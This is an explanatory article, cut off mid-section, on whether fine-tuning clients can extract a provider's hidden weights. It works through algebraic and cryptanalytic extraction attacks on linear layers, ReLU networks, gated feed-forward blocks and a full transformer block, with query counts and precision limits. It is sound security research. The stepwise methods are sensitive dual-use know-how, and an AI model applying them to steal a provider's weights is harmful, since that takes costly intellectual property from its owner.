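# Can hidden model weights be recovered through split fine-tuning, emulators or adapters?

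## What is kept secret, and what would count as recovering it?

In fine-tuning without weight disclosure, a customer trains a machine-learning model further on its own data while the model's owner withholds some or all of the weights, the numbers the model acquired in its original training. The owner is the *provider*, which wants to keep the weights secret. The customer is the *client* and also the possible attacker, since the messages it receives are computed with the hidden weights and may carry traces of them. How much a client can reconstruct depends on which messages a scheme sends it and, just as much, on what counts as success. A copy that answers most questions as the original does is far easier to get than the original weights.

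### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define a layer as a linear operation paired with a non-linear one. Training sets the multipliers in the linear operation, which are the weights; the non-linear operation stays fixed. A common choice for it is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output might look like this:

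$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = 3h_1 - h_2$$

For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons produce (1, 2), and the output is 3 − 2 = 1. The pair (1, 2) is an activation, the vector of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

Suppose the right answer is 2 and the loss, which measures error, is $(y-2)^2$. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a number in the network changes. At $y = 1$ the loss falls at a rate of 2 as $y$ rises, so the gradient for $y$ is −2. The activations enter $y$ with weights 3 and −1, so their gradient is (−6, 2). The gradient for the two output weights is (−2, −4). Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the output weights go from (3, −1) to (3.2, −0.6), and the network now outputs 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.

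Large language models learn the same way, with more layers and far more text. Pre-training uses billions to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. It often changes only a small part of the model, called the adapter, and leaves the rest frozen. In the example, the output weights served as the adapter.

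The example also shows how a gradient can leak weights. Suppose the client owns the hidden layer and the provider owns the output layer, with both layers as they were before the update. The client sends the activation (1, 2) and gets back the gradient (−6, 2), which is the provider's secret pair (3, −1) multiplied by −2, so the client learns the weights up to a common factor from one message. When several layers are hidden, with ReLUs between them, the client can't read the weights this directly from any single message.

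### Why a provider allows fine-tuning at all

Good models cost a lot to make. Training a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters took 1.4 trillion tokens of text and 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors, according to *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Jagielski and colleagues add that the search for a good architecture and training recipe often costs more than the final run. They also say that guarding weights improves security, because someone who holds a model can study it at leisure for inputs that make it fail, or test whether a particular record was in its training data.

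The client has data that would make the model better at some task, but it may be unwilling or legally unable to upload them. In *Offsite-Tuning*, Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) treat the two constraints as one problem, in which neither party can give the other what it has. They also point out that many clients would struggle to run the full model even if they had the weights, because GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, needs 350 gigabytes of processor memory just to run.

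Federated learning, the best-known way of training on private data, lets clients keep their data to themselves but does not hide the model from them. Each client trains a complete local copy of the model and sends back updates. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* that a free-rider can then download the latest model and keep it.

### Four arrangements that withhold weights

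*Split fine-tuning* divides a model's layers between two computers. In the two-part version, the client runs the first layers on its data and sends the resulting activations to the provider, together with the labels (the right answers). The provider runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, works backwards through its layers and returns the gradient for the activations it received. With language models, this reveals the client's text to the provider, because the labels are the input text shifted by one token (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*). A *U-shaped split* avoids sending the labels, because the client keeps the first and last layers and computes the loss itself while the provider runs the middle layers, but it doubles the traffic.

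*Offsite tuning*, Xiao and colleagues' scheme, needs no such back-and-forth. The provider sends the client a few of the model's original layers, which serve as the adapter, and an emulator, which is a compressed stand-in for the remaining layers. In their preferred version, the emulator is those remaining layers with some dropped. The client trains the adapter with the emulator's help and returns the adapter to the provider, who inserts it into the full model to produce the plug-in model.

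A *hosted fine-tuning service* keeps the whole model on the provider's machines. OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a procedure in which the client uploads at least ten example conversations and chooses a base model and a few settings. The client gets back loss and accuracy figures, along with names it can use to send prompts to the tuned model and to checkpoints (versions saved during training). OpenAI is closing this service. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other companies still offer hosted fine-tuning and give the client more control. In Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, described in *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the client writes its own training loop, with its own loss and rewards, and runs it through the company's programming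 interface.

The fourth arrangement is the *exchange of LoRA adapters*. A LoRA adapter adds a low-rank update, the product of two thin matrices, to a frozen weight matrix, so its file is small and easy to share. Xiao and colleagues note that computing an adapter normally requires the entire model on the training machine. If that machine is the client's, the base model is not secret from the client. The provider withholds the base model when it trains on its own machines and releases only the adapter or a merged checkpoint, a set of weights that already includes the update. A client with a merged checkpoint has a complete working model, and only the base model from before the update is still secret.

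| Arrangement | Client holds | Client sends | Client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split fine-tuning, two parts | First layers, data, labels | Activations and labels | Gradients for those activations |
| Split fine-tuning, U-shaped | First and last layers, data, labels | Activations from its first layers; gradients for the provider's output | The provider's output activations; gradients for the activations it sent |
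| Offsite tuning | Data, adapter, emulator | The trained adapter | Adapter and emulator at the start; later, answers from the plug-in model |
| Hosted service | Data, in some services also the training code | Examples, settings, prompts | A model to query; loss and accuracy figures |
| Exchange of LoRA adapters, base withheld | Data | Training examples | A LoRA adapter or a merged checkpoint |

A U-shaped split shows the client more of the provider's model than a two-part split does. In a two-part split, the client receives only a gradient from the provider's layers and never sees what they compute. The U-shaped split is designed to protect the client's labels, which it does by letting the client see both what goes into the hidden block and what comes out.

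### Three grades of success

Let $f$ be the provider's model and $\hat f$ the attacker's copy. The most demanding goal is *exact recovery*, which means obtaining the hidden weights themselves, up to changes that leave the model's behaviour identical. Such a copy satisfies $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction.

Below it comes the *surrogate*, a model that the attacker trains to behave like the hidden one, without necessarily sharing its weights. The usual method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Fidelity measures how well it worked, as the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer:

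$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat f(x) = f(x)\big]$$

The value depends on $D$, the collection of inputs the tester draws from. A surrogate may agree with the original on nearly all ordinary photographs but differ from it on unusual ones.

The easiest goal is a surrogate $\hat f$ that is *accurate* on a task. Accuracy is $\Pr[\hat f(x) = y]$, where $y$ is the true answer, so it does not measure agreement with the provider's model. Suppose the provider's model gets 90 of 100 test questions right. A surrogate that gets all 100 right agrees with it on only 90, a fidelity of 90 percent. A surrogate that also gets 90 right, but misses ten different questions, agrees with it on 80.

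Whether accuracy or fidelity matters depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who wants a working image classifier needs only accuracy. Fidelity matters to someone preparing an attack on the provider's service, because an input that fools a faithful surrogate is more likely to fool the original too. High accuracy or fidelity doesn't show that the attacker has the weights. Even retraining with all the training data and settings did not recover them in a study cited by *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), where the best replica reached 93.4 percent fidelity.

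### Why "exact" means "up to symmetries"

No attacker who sees only a network's behaviour can pin down every weight, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. In the small network above, let the two hidden neurons trade places:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = -h_1 + 3h_2$$

The lists of weights differ, yet the output is the same for every input, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the rule for a hidden layer of any width:

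$$\sum_{j} \mathbf{a}_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_{\pi(j)}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b_{\pi(j)}\big) = \sum_{j} \mathbf{a}_{j}\,\sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_{j}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b_{j}\big)$$

Neuron $j$ has incoming weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, an added constant $b_j$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf{a}_j$. The non-linear function is $\sigma$, and $\pi$ is any reordering of the neurons in a layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has more than $10^{2567}$ orderings.

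In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor also leaves the output unchanged. For example, the first hidden neuron's incoming weights can be doubled from (2, −1) to (4, −2) if its outgoing weight is halved from 3 to 1.5. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) therefore targets the whole class of weight settings that reordering and rescaling turn into one another. Jagielski and colleagues mention that an owner can also add a dead neuron to a network without changing its output.

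A thief who recovers the neurons in a different order still has a model that runs just as well and can be trained further, so uncertainty about the order gives a provider little protection. Split fine-tuning also reduces that uncertainty, because activations pass between the computers in a fixed order. The client therefore knows the order of the values at the boundary, and only neurons inside the provider's part can be reordered without the client noticing.

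Researchers have achieved exact recovery in this sense on commercial models, but only for a single layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the ordinary query interface to extract the entire final projection matrix of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, up to symmetries, for under 20 dollars. Exact recovery of a whole network would be harder to confirm. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, even when both sets of weights are available. Researchers who attack their own model can match up the neurons and compare weights, but an outside attacker can only check whether the two models' outputs agree on a sample of inputs.

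### The attacker's abilities

The client considered here uses only the access the arrangement gives it and does not break into the provider's machines. An honest-but-curious client follows the protocol and analyses the messages it receives, so its traffic looks like any other client's. A malicious client chooses what it sends in order to learn more. It might submit random noise instead of data, or repeat one input with every possible label and collect a gradient for each. In a U-shaped split, the client computes the loss itself, so it can return any gradient vector it likes. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a review of attacks on split training, also distinguishes passive from active attackers and treats active attacks as potentially more serious.

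The attacker's prior knowledge also matters. Li and colleagues assume a client that knows its own layers completely and the architecture and loss function of the provider's layers, but not their weights. The provider returns gradients but no predictions. The client's data may be noise, a related public dataset or part of the original training data. Assuming a known architecture is generous to an attacker of commercial models, since even the width of ada and babbage was unconfirmed until Carlini and colleagues measured it. But fine-tuning gives the attacker more consistent gradients for the same query than training from scratch does, because the provider's layers stay frozen or change very slowly.

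### The better-studied threat runs the other way

Most security research on split training treats the provider as the attacker and the client's data as the secret. In *UnSplit* (2022), by Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, an honest-but-curious server that knows only the architecture of the client's layers recovers the client's inputs and builds a working clone of those layers. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, sort the known attacks into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation. Their list includes "functionality stealing", in which the server copies the client's part of the model as a step towards the client's data. Neither this taxonomy nor the survey by Liu and colleagues has a category for a client that extracts the provider's weights. Recent work has the same focus. *Privacy-Preserving Split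 Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes the server knows all the model's weights on both sides of the cut and examines only whether the client's text stays private.

The gap reflects what researchers have studied and isn't evidence that providers are safe. Li and colleagues describe their 2023 attacks as the first to show that a client can extract the server's part of the model in split federated learning. They also found a tradeoff between the two threats when choosing where to split the model. Giving the client more layers makes its data harder to reconstruct from the activations it sends, but leaves the provider fewer layers to hide.

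## When do inputs, outputs and gradients determine the hidden weights exactly?

If the provider hides only one linear layer, a client that sees the layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights with basic algebra. Non-linear functions make this harder, and so do additional hidden layers, because the client can't see what passes between the layers. In 2026 researchers recovered a whole transformer block from its inputs and outputs, but large language models stack dozens of these blocks.

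### One linear layer

Let the hidden layer compute $y = Wx$, where $W$ is a 2-by-2 matrix. The client submits (1, 0) and receives (2, 1), which is the first column of $W$. It then submits (1, 1) and receives (1, 2). Since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second column must be (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (−1, 1), and so

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A client can recover the weights $W$ of a linear layer with $d$-dimensional inputs from any $d$ linearly independent inputs and their outputs. It writes the inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the outputs as the columns of $Y$, and computes $W = YX^{-1}$. When $d = 2$, any two inputs work as long as neither is a multiple of the other. If the layer also adds a constant, the client needs one more query. The client doesn't have to choose the inputs, because the activations of several thousand ordinary tokens usually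 suffice for a layer 4,096 wide, although nearly dependent inputs magnify rounding errors.

Gradients give the same matrix. Backpropagation turns the gradient at the layer's output, $g_y$, into the gradient at its input, $g_x = W^{\top} g_y$. In a U-shaped split, the client supplies $g_y$. Sending (1, 0) returns the first row of $W$, (2, −1), and sending (0, 1) returns the second row, (1, 1).

In a two-part split the provider computes $g_y$ and keeps it, so the client in the earlier example, which received (−6, 2), knew the secret weights (3, −1) only up to a common factor. A second label for the same activation determines the factor. Under squared loss the client receives $2(f - t)\,w$, where $f$ is the provider's output, $t$ the label and $w$ the weights. Label 2 gave (−6, 2), and label 0 gives (6, −2). Subtracting the first from the second gives (12, −4), which is $2 \times (2 - 0) = 4$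 times the weights, so $w$ = (3, −1). This works only if the provider's weights stay the same between the two messages, as they do when they are frozen.

If the provider applies two linear layers in a row, computing $y = BAx$, every output and gradient depends only on the product $BA$. The client can find this product but not $A$ and $B$ separately, because replacing $B$ with $BP^{-1}$ and $A$ with $PA$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible $P$.

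### A hidden layer of ReLUs

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons and a single output:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i^{\top} x,\, 0)$$

Their attacker chooses an input and receives both the output $f(x)$ and the gradient $\nabla f(x)$. The theorem assumes that the weight vectors $A_i$ have length 1, which rescaling can always arrange, and that they are linearly independent. Then, with probability $1 - \delta$, the algorithm finds a network that equals $f$ on every input, using

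$$O\!\left(h \log \frac{h}{\delta}\right)$$

queries. The number of inputs, $d$, does not appear in the count. The network has $dh + h$ parameters and each query returns about $d$ numbers, so no algorithm could manage with many fewer than $h$ queries. An attacker who receives only outputs can approximate the gradients from them, at the price of roughly $d$ times as many queries.

The algorithm uses the flat boundary, $A_i^{\top} x = 0$, where each neuron switches on or off. These boundaries divide the input space into cells. Within each cell the same neurons are active, so the gradient is constant and equals the sum of $w_i A_i$ over those neurons. The attacker draws a random line through the space and compares the gradients at two points on it. If they differ, at least one boundary lies between the points, and the attacker halves the interval repeatedly until it almost certainly contains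 just one. Subtracting the gradients on the two sides gives $\pm w_i A_i$. After $h$ such searches, the attacker has $w_i A_i$ for every neuron, up to sign.

The small network from the first section, $y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, shows what the missing sign means. Its gradient is (−1, −1) at the point (0, 1) and (5, −4) at the point (1, 1), a jump of (6, −3). This jump could come from a neuron $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ switching on or a neuron $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 2x_1)$ switching off. The two neurons share a boundary but are active on opposite sides of it, and they differ by $3(2x_1 - x_2)$, a linear function with no boundary. So the attacker can learn from the jumps where each neuron switches, but not on which side it is active.

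Milli and colleagues find the active sides with $2h$ further output queries and a system of linear equations. For this kind of network, an attacker who receives only gradients can also find them, because a full gradient contains more information than the jumps. Suppose the attacker knows that the two jumps are, up to sign, (6, −3) and (1, 1). The gradient at the input $x = (1, 1)$ is (5, −4), which can be written as a combination of the jumps in only one way, (6, −3) − (1, 1). Neither coefficient is zero, so both neurons are active at $x$, which determines their active sides. The gradient also gives the output, because a network without added constants satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^{\top} x$, here 5 − 4 = 1. The only thing an attacker can never learn from gradients is a constant added to the final output.

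The theorem does not apply to language models as it stands. Its linear independence condition means that the hidden layer can't have more neurons than inputs, but the comparable layers of transformers are usually several times wider than their input. Milli and colleagues also left open whether the result extends to a third layer. For other network shapes, they fitted a surrogate model to the observed gradients.

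### Deeper ReLU networks

Cryptographers have since carried exact recovery to deeper networks, mostly with outputs alone. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, trace the line of work to a 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov and set out the method that later attacks share. The attacker looks for a critical point, an input at which some neuron receives exactly zero. It then steps a small distance $\delta$ in both directions and computes

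$$F(x + \delta) + F(x - \delta) - 2F(x)$$

Inside a cell, the network is linear and the result is zero. At a critical point of a neuron with weights $a$, the result is proportional to $|a^{\top}\delta|$, so a few choices of $\delta$ determine $a$ up to sign and scale. Once the attacker has recovered every neuron in the first layer and determined the signs, it can calculate the inputs to the second layer and repeat the process there.

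This peeling works very well on shallow networks. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which studies a variant of ReLU, reports a largest weight error of about $10^{-11}$ on a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, after about 50,000 queries. In deeper networks, errors from earlier layers carry over to later ones. The same paper notes that some earlier experiments avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker already knew all the preceding layers exactly.

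According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), flaws in the standard method had kept attackers from recovering hidden layers beyond the third. The paper's attack extracts at least eight hidden layers by improving numerical precision and sign recovery. Floating-point rounding errors remain the main obstacle to going deeper when the attacker has to recover every layer.

Attackers who see only the winning class, without scores, need far more queries. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. The attack used about 21 million queries to recover the first layer's weights (still without signs), 1.8 billion for the second layer, and 4.9 billion for 26 neurons of the third, where it stopped. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign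 Recovery* (2026) describes a complete attack on networks with four and six hidden layers, each only 16 neurons wide. Errors from earlier layers again accumulate.

Some neurons also stay active on every input, so they have no boundary to find. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) finds that recovering these neurons becomes exponentially harder with depth, and that missing even one adds an unavoidable error to later layers.

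Recent work has removed other restrictions. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended the attacks from ReLU to smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which language models use. Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every convolutional image network they tested, so hiding the architecture is weak protection. However, some of this recent work still relies on inside access. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker gradients, hidden activations and some of the victim's parameters.

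### Gated feed-forward blocks and the cost of rounding

A transformer block has two parts. Attention mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In many current language models the feed-forward part is gated:

$$y = W_o\big(\sigma(W_g x) \odot (W_u x)\big)$$

Each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, a gate $\sigma(w_g^{\top} x)$ and a value $w_u^{\top} x$. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovers gate directions from second derivatives, because $\sigma$ is smooth and has no sharp bend to search for. In the block's matrix of second derivatives, each unit contributes the rank-one matrix $w_g w_g^{\top}$, while $w_u$ appears only in cross terms with $w_g$. Shi and Fu estimated second derivatives from groups of four nearby queries, computed the space of matrices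 they span, and searched it for rank-one matrices. Each one they found gives a gate's direction, up to sign.

They recovered the rest by querying opposite inputs, $x$ and $-x$. Half the difference of the two outputs doesn't depend on the signs of the gates. Measuring it at small and large inputs gives the length of each gate vector and the matching value and output weights. Half the sum depends linearly on the signs, so the attacker can solve for all of them at once.

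On six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, Shi and Fu recovered 128 of each block's 1,024 outputs and needed about 28.5 million queries for a typical layer. The median output error was between $3.9 \times 10^{-8}$ and $8.8 \times 10^{-6}$. These tests ran in FP64, which has about 16 significant digits. Language models normally run in much less precise formats, such as FP32 (about seven digits), FP16 (about three) and BF16 (between two and three). When the same model ran in BF16, the median error rose to 4.6 percent, and only 2.19 percent of the recovered weights matched the stored ones exactly. Most of the recovered gate directions were still nearly right, but the worst one was almost perpendicular to the true direction.

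BF16 rounding hides the signal at the step size Shi and Fu used in FP64. They shifted their inputs by steps of about 0.003. If the second derivative is 1, combining the four outputs leaves a signal of $4 \times 0.003^2 = 0.000036$, but neighbouring BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. The attacker can take larger steps, and Shi and Fu used a step of 5 in a test that rounded only the returned outputs to BF16. But the curvature changes over such a distance, which makes the estimate less accurate.

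Rounding can also make different weights indistinguishable. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers an attacker who measures a processor's power use, which a fine-tuning client cannot do. In a simulation without noise, 150,000 measurements were not enough to recover all of a model's weights correctly, while fewer than ten are enough to recover an AES cipher key. The paper attributes this partly to the limited precision of floating-point numbers.

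### A full transformer block

Shi and Fu fed inputs directly into the feed-forward part and read its output. In a real block, attention comes first and the attacker sees only the combined result. Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered the whole block in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (2026), including two normalisation steps and two residual connections. The normalisation steps rescale each token's vector to a standard size, and the residual connections add each part's input back to its output.

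The attacker knows the architecture: the type of feed-forward network, the widths, the number of attention heads (parallel attention units) and the normalisation constants. It may submit any sequence of vectors up to a certain size, not just vectors that correspond to real words. It receives only the block's output for the last token, with no gradients or internal values. The block has no positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the text.

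The attack has four stages. The query counts below are for the largest gated block, which has width 256, eight heads and 1,049,088 parameters.

1. *Combined attention map.* The attacker submits a single token. Attention has nothing else to attend to, so it applies one fixed matrix $M$, the sum of all the heads' value matrices, to the normalised token $u$. For tiny opposite tokens the feed-forward part nearly cancels out:

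$$\frac{F(x) - F(-x)}{2} - x = uM + O(\lVert u \rVert^3)$$

What remains is the one-layer problem of solving for $M$, at a cost of 32,776 queries.

2. *Feed-forward network.* With $M$ known, the attacker can calculate what enters the feed-forward part for any single token and subtract the residual from the output. That gives clean input-output pairs. Zheng and colleagues fit a wider network to these pairs and compute second derivatives from the fitted network, which avoids the tiny steps that rounding spoils. Shi and Fu's rank-one search then finds the gates. This stage takes 36,864 queries.

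3. *Attention heads.* The attacker submits a short sequence and its negative, and uses the recovered feed-forward network to work backwards to the attention output. Specially built sequences make each head respond along a known curve, which lets the attacker tell the heads apart and then fill in their matrices. This is the most expensive stage, with 185,648 queries.

4. *Refinement.* The attacker adjusts all its estimates together until they fit the outputs of the complete block, using another 12,800 queries.

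The attacker uses 268,088 queries in total, about one for every four parameters, which is possible because each answer contains 256 numbers. Attention multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix with nothing non-linear between them, so the attacker finds their product but not the separate matrices, just as with two linear layers in a row.

For the largest ReLU block, with 788,224 parameters and 368,432 queries, Zheng and colleagues report these relative errors:

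| Number format | Worst feed-forward neuron | Worst attention head | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | $1.2 \times 10^{-14}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| FP32 | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| FP16 | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| BF16 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.66% |

All 72 runs, across five block sizes, succeeded. The largest output errors were $2.2 \times 10^{-15}$ in FP64, $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$ in FP32, 0.11 percent in FP16 and 0.82 percent in BF16. The FP64 recovery is effectively exact. In BF16 the attacker gets a block that behaves almost identically, but some of its weights are off by a percent or more. BF16 rounds numbers by up to 0.4 percent, so an attack using BF16 outputs can't do much better. All the blocks had random weights, and Zheng and colleagues leave trained models, positional encodings and several connected blocks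 to future work.

### From one block to a stack

The attack doesn't extend directly to two blocks because its first stage fails. For a single token with very small values, a gated block acts like multiplication by a matrix $B = I + M/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is the constant in the normalisation. Two blocks in a row act like $B_1 B_2$, so the same queries give only the product. Without $M_1$, the attacker can't calculate the input to the first feed-forward network and so can't start the second stage.

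Larger inputs bring out the non-linear behaviour and can in principle separate the blocks. Zheng and colleagues describe concurrent work by Lin and colleagues, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers* (2026), that does this by varying the scale of the inputs and using known positional encodings. The attack receives the final vectors of all tokens, and it targets small synthetic models that run in a 128-bit format with about 34 significant digits.

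The extra digits matter because errors grow from layer to layer. Suppose each recovered block multiplies the error from the previous one by ten. An initial error of $10^{-15}$, as in FP64, would reach 0.1 percent after twelve more blocks, while an initial error of 0.8 percent, as in BF16, would reach 80 percent after two. Nobody has measured the true factor for trained language models, but the same kind of error growth limited the ReLU attacks.

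Depth protects the weights only while the inner activations stay hidden. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a scheme that gives the client the inner activations in scrambled order. They aligned the scrambled activations and, with about a dollar's worth of queries, recovered the weights of two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m. The recovered weights differed from the originals by between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$.

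### What a split fine-tuning client can use

Split fine-tuning lets a client feed arbitrary vectors into the provider's layers, and what the client gets back depends on how the model is split. An ordinary user of a language model can enter only text and see only the model's final outputs. Shi and Fu say the main open step towards an attack on a complete model is working out a single block's responses from those outputs.

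| Attack | Access it requires | Two-part split | U-shaped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving one linear layer | Inputs with outputs, or with gradients | Gradients; a second label fixes the scale if there is one output | Both |
| Milli and colleagues | Chosen inputs, outputs and gradients of a one-output ReLU network | Loss gradients, from which a client can derive the rest | Both, but for many outputs at once |
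| Shi and Fu | Chosen inputs and outputs of one feed-forward part | No outputs | Only if the provider hides nothing else |
| Zheng and colleagues | Chosen inputs and last-token outputs of one block without positional encoding | No outputs | Yes, if the provider hides one such block |
| Lin and colleagues | Chosen inputs and all final vectors, in 128-bit arithmetic | No outputs | All final vectors, but in ordinary precision |

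A provider that hides only one block in a U-shaped split should therefore assume that a client can recover it, at least to within the precision of the format. The number of queries needed would not stop a client, since fine-tuning on a few million tokens already involves more activation vectors than the number of queries Zheng and colleagues used. Their attack would need changes to handle positional encodings, but Lin and colleagues' work suggests that known encodings are no barrier in principle.

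The U-shaped client has an advantage over all the transformer attackers because it also receives gradients. If it returns a gradient with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the provider's backward pass computes the derivatives of that one output without small steps. To estimate a second derivative, the client compares two gradients. With a step of 0.1 in each direction and a second derivative of 1, the gradients differ by 0.2. The four-output method yields a signal of only 0.04, about five times the spacing of BF16 numbers near 1. Gradients should therefore make curvature attacks more robust to rounding, but neither Shi and Fu nor Zheng and colleagues tested this.

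The two-part client never sees an output, but its labels give it some control. Language models are trained with cross-entropy loss, for which the returned gradient is $J^{\top}(p - e_t)$. Here $p$ is the model's list of predicted probabilities, $e_t$ has a 1 at the label $t$ and zeros elsewhere, and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. If the client sends the same activations twice and changes one label from $t$ to $t'$, the unknown $p$ drops out of the difference:

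$$J^{\top}(p - e_t) - J^{\top}(p - e_{t'}) = J^{\top}(e_{t'} - e_t)$$

The client now has the exact gradient of the gap between two logits. If the provider hides one linear layer, this gradient gives the difference between two rows of the weight matrix. If the provider hides a stack of transformer blocks, the gradient gives precise measurements of the function those blocks compute, but no published method can yet recover the weights from such measurements at full scale. Attacks on split training instead use such gradients to train a surrogate.

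## How much of the provider's part can a client rebuild in split fine-tuning?

A client can build a near-perfect substitute for the provider's hidden layers in a small image classifier if there are only a few of them. Li and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a client that received gradients but no predictions. Their most effective attack relied on the layers the client already held and did not use the gradients. No one appears to have published an attack of this kind on a split language model.

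### One training step, message by message

In a two-part split, let $C$ be the client's layers and $S$ the provider's. One training step runs as follows:

1. The client runs a batch of examples $x$ through its own layers and gets the activations $A = C(x)$. It learns nothing new here, since it holds these layers.
2. The client sends $A$ and the labels $y$ to the provider.
3. The provider runs its layers, computes the loss $\mathcal{L}(S(A), y)$ and works backwards. If some of its weights are trainable, it updates them. The client sees none of this.
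4. The provider returns the gradient $\nabla_A \mathcal{L}$, which has one number for every number in $A$. The client learns the slope of the loss at this one point and for this one label.
5. The client carries the gradient back through its own layers and updates them.

Li and colleagues studied split federated learning, in which many clients do split training in parallel. After each pass over the data, the server averages the clients' layers and sends the result to all of them, so each client always has the latest client-side model.

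In a U-shaped split, the client has layers at both ends. With $f_A$ for the first part, $f_B$ for the provider's middle part and $f_C$ for the last, the messages are:

1. The client sends $s_A = f_A(x)$.
2. The provider returns $s_B = f_B(s_A)$. The client now has an input to the hidden layers and the matching output.
3. The client runs $f_C$, compares the prediction with its private label, and sends back the gradient at the provider's output, $g = \nabla_{s_B} \mathcal{L}$.
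4. The provider returns the gradient at its input:

$$\nabla_{s_A} \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial f_B}{\partial s_A}\right)^{\!\top} g$$

The matrix in this formula contains the slope of every output of the hidden layers with respect to every input. The client knows $g$, so each reply gives it one known combination of those slopes. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, the provider's middle part stays frozen and only the client's two parts are trained, so every reply in a training run combines slopes of the same function.

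In one example, from *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the client holds the first two and last two of the 32 transformer blocks in the language model LLaMA2-chat-7B, along with the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The provider keeps the 28 blocks in between, which contain about 5.7 billion weights. The model's activations are 4,096 numbers wide, so the client receives 8,192 numbers per token, half of them outputs and half gradients. Fine-tuning on a million tokens therefore gives the client about eight billion numbers, more than there are hidden weights. The client would have enough data, but it still might not be able to solve for the weights.

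When the client generates text with the split model after training, it still sends activations and receives outputs for every new token, but it no longer receives gradients.

### Five attacks on an image classifier

Li and colleagues attacked VGG-11, an 11-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The victim model classified 91.89 percent of the validation images correctly. In the fine-tuning experiments, its weights stayed fixed and the attacker could make 100,000 gradient queries. The attacker built a surrogate from the client's layers and a randomly initialised copy of the provider's layers, which it then trained. The five attacks differ in how they get the training signal.

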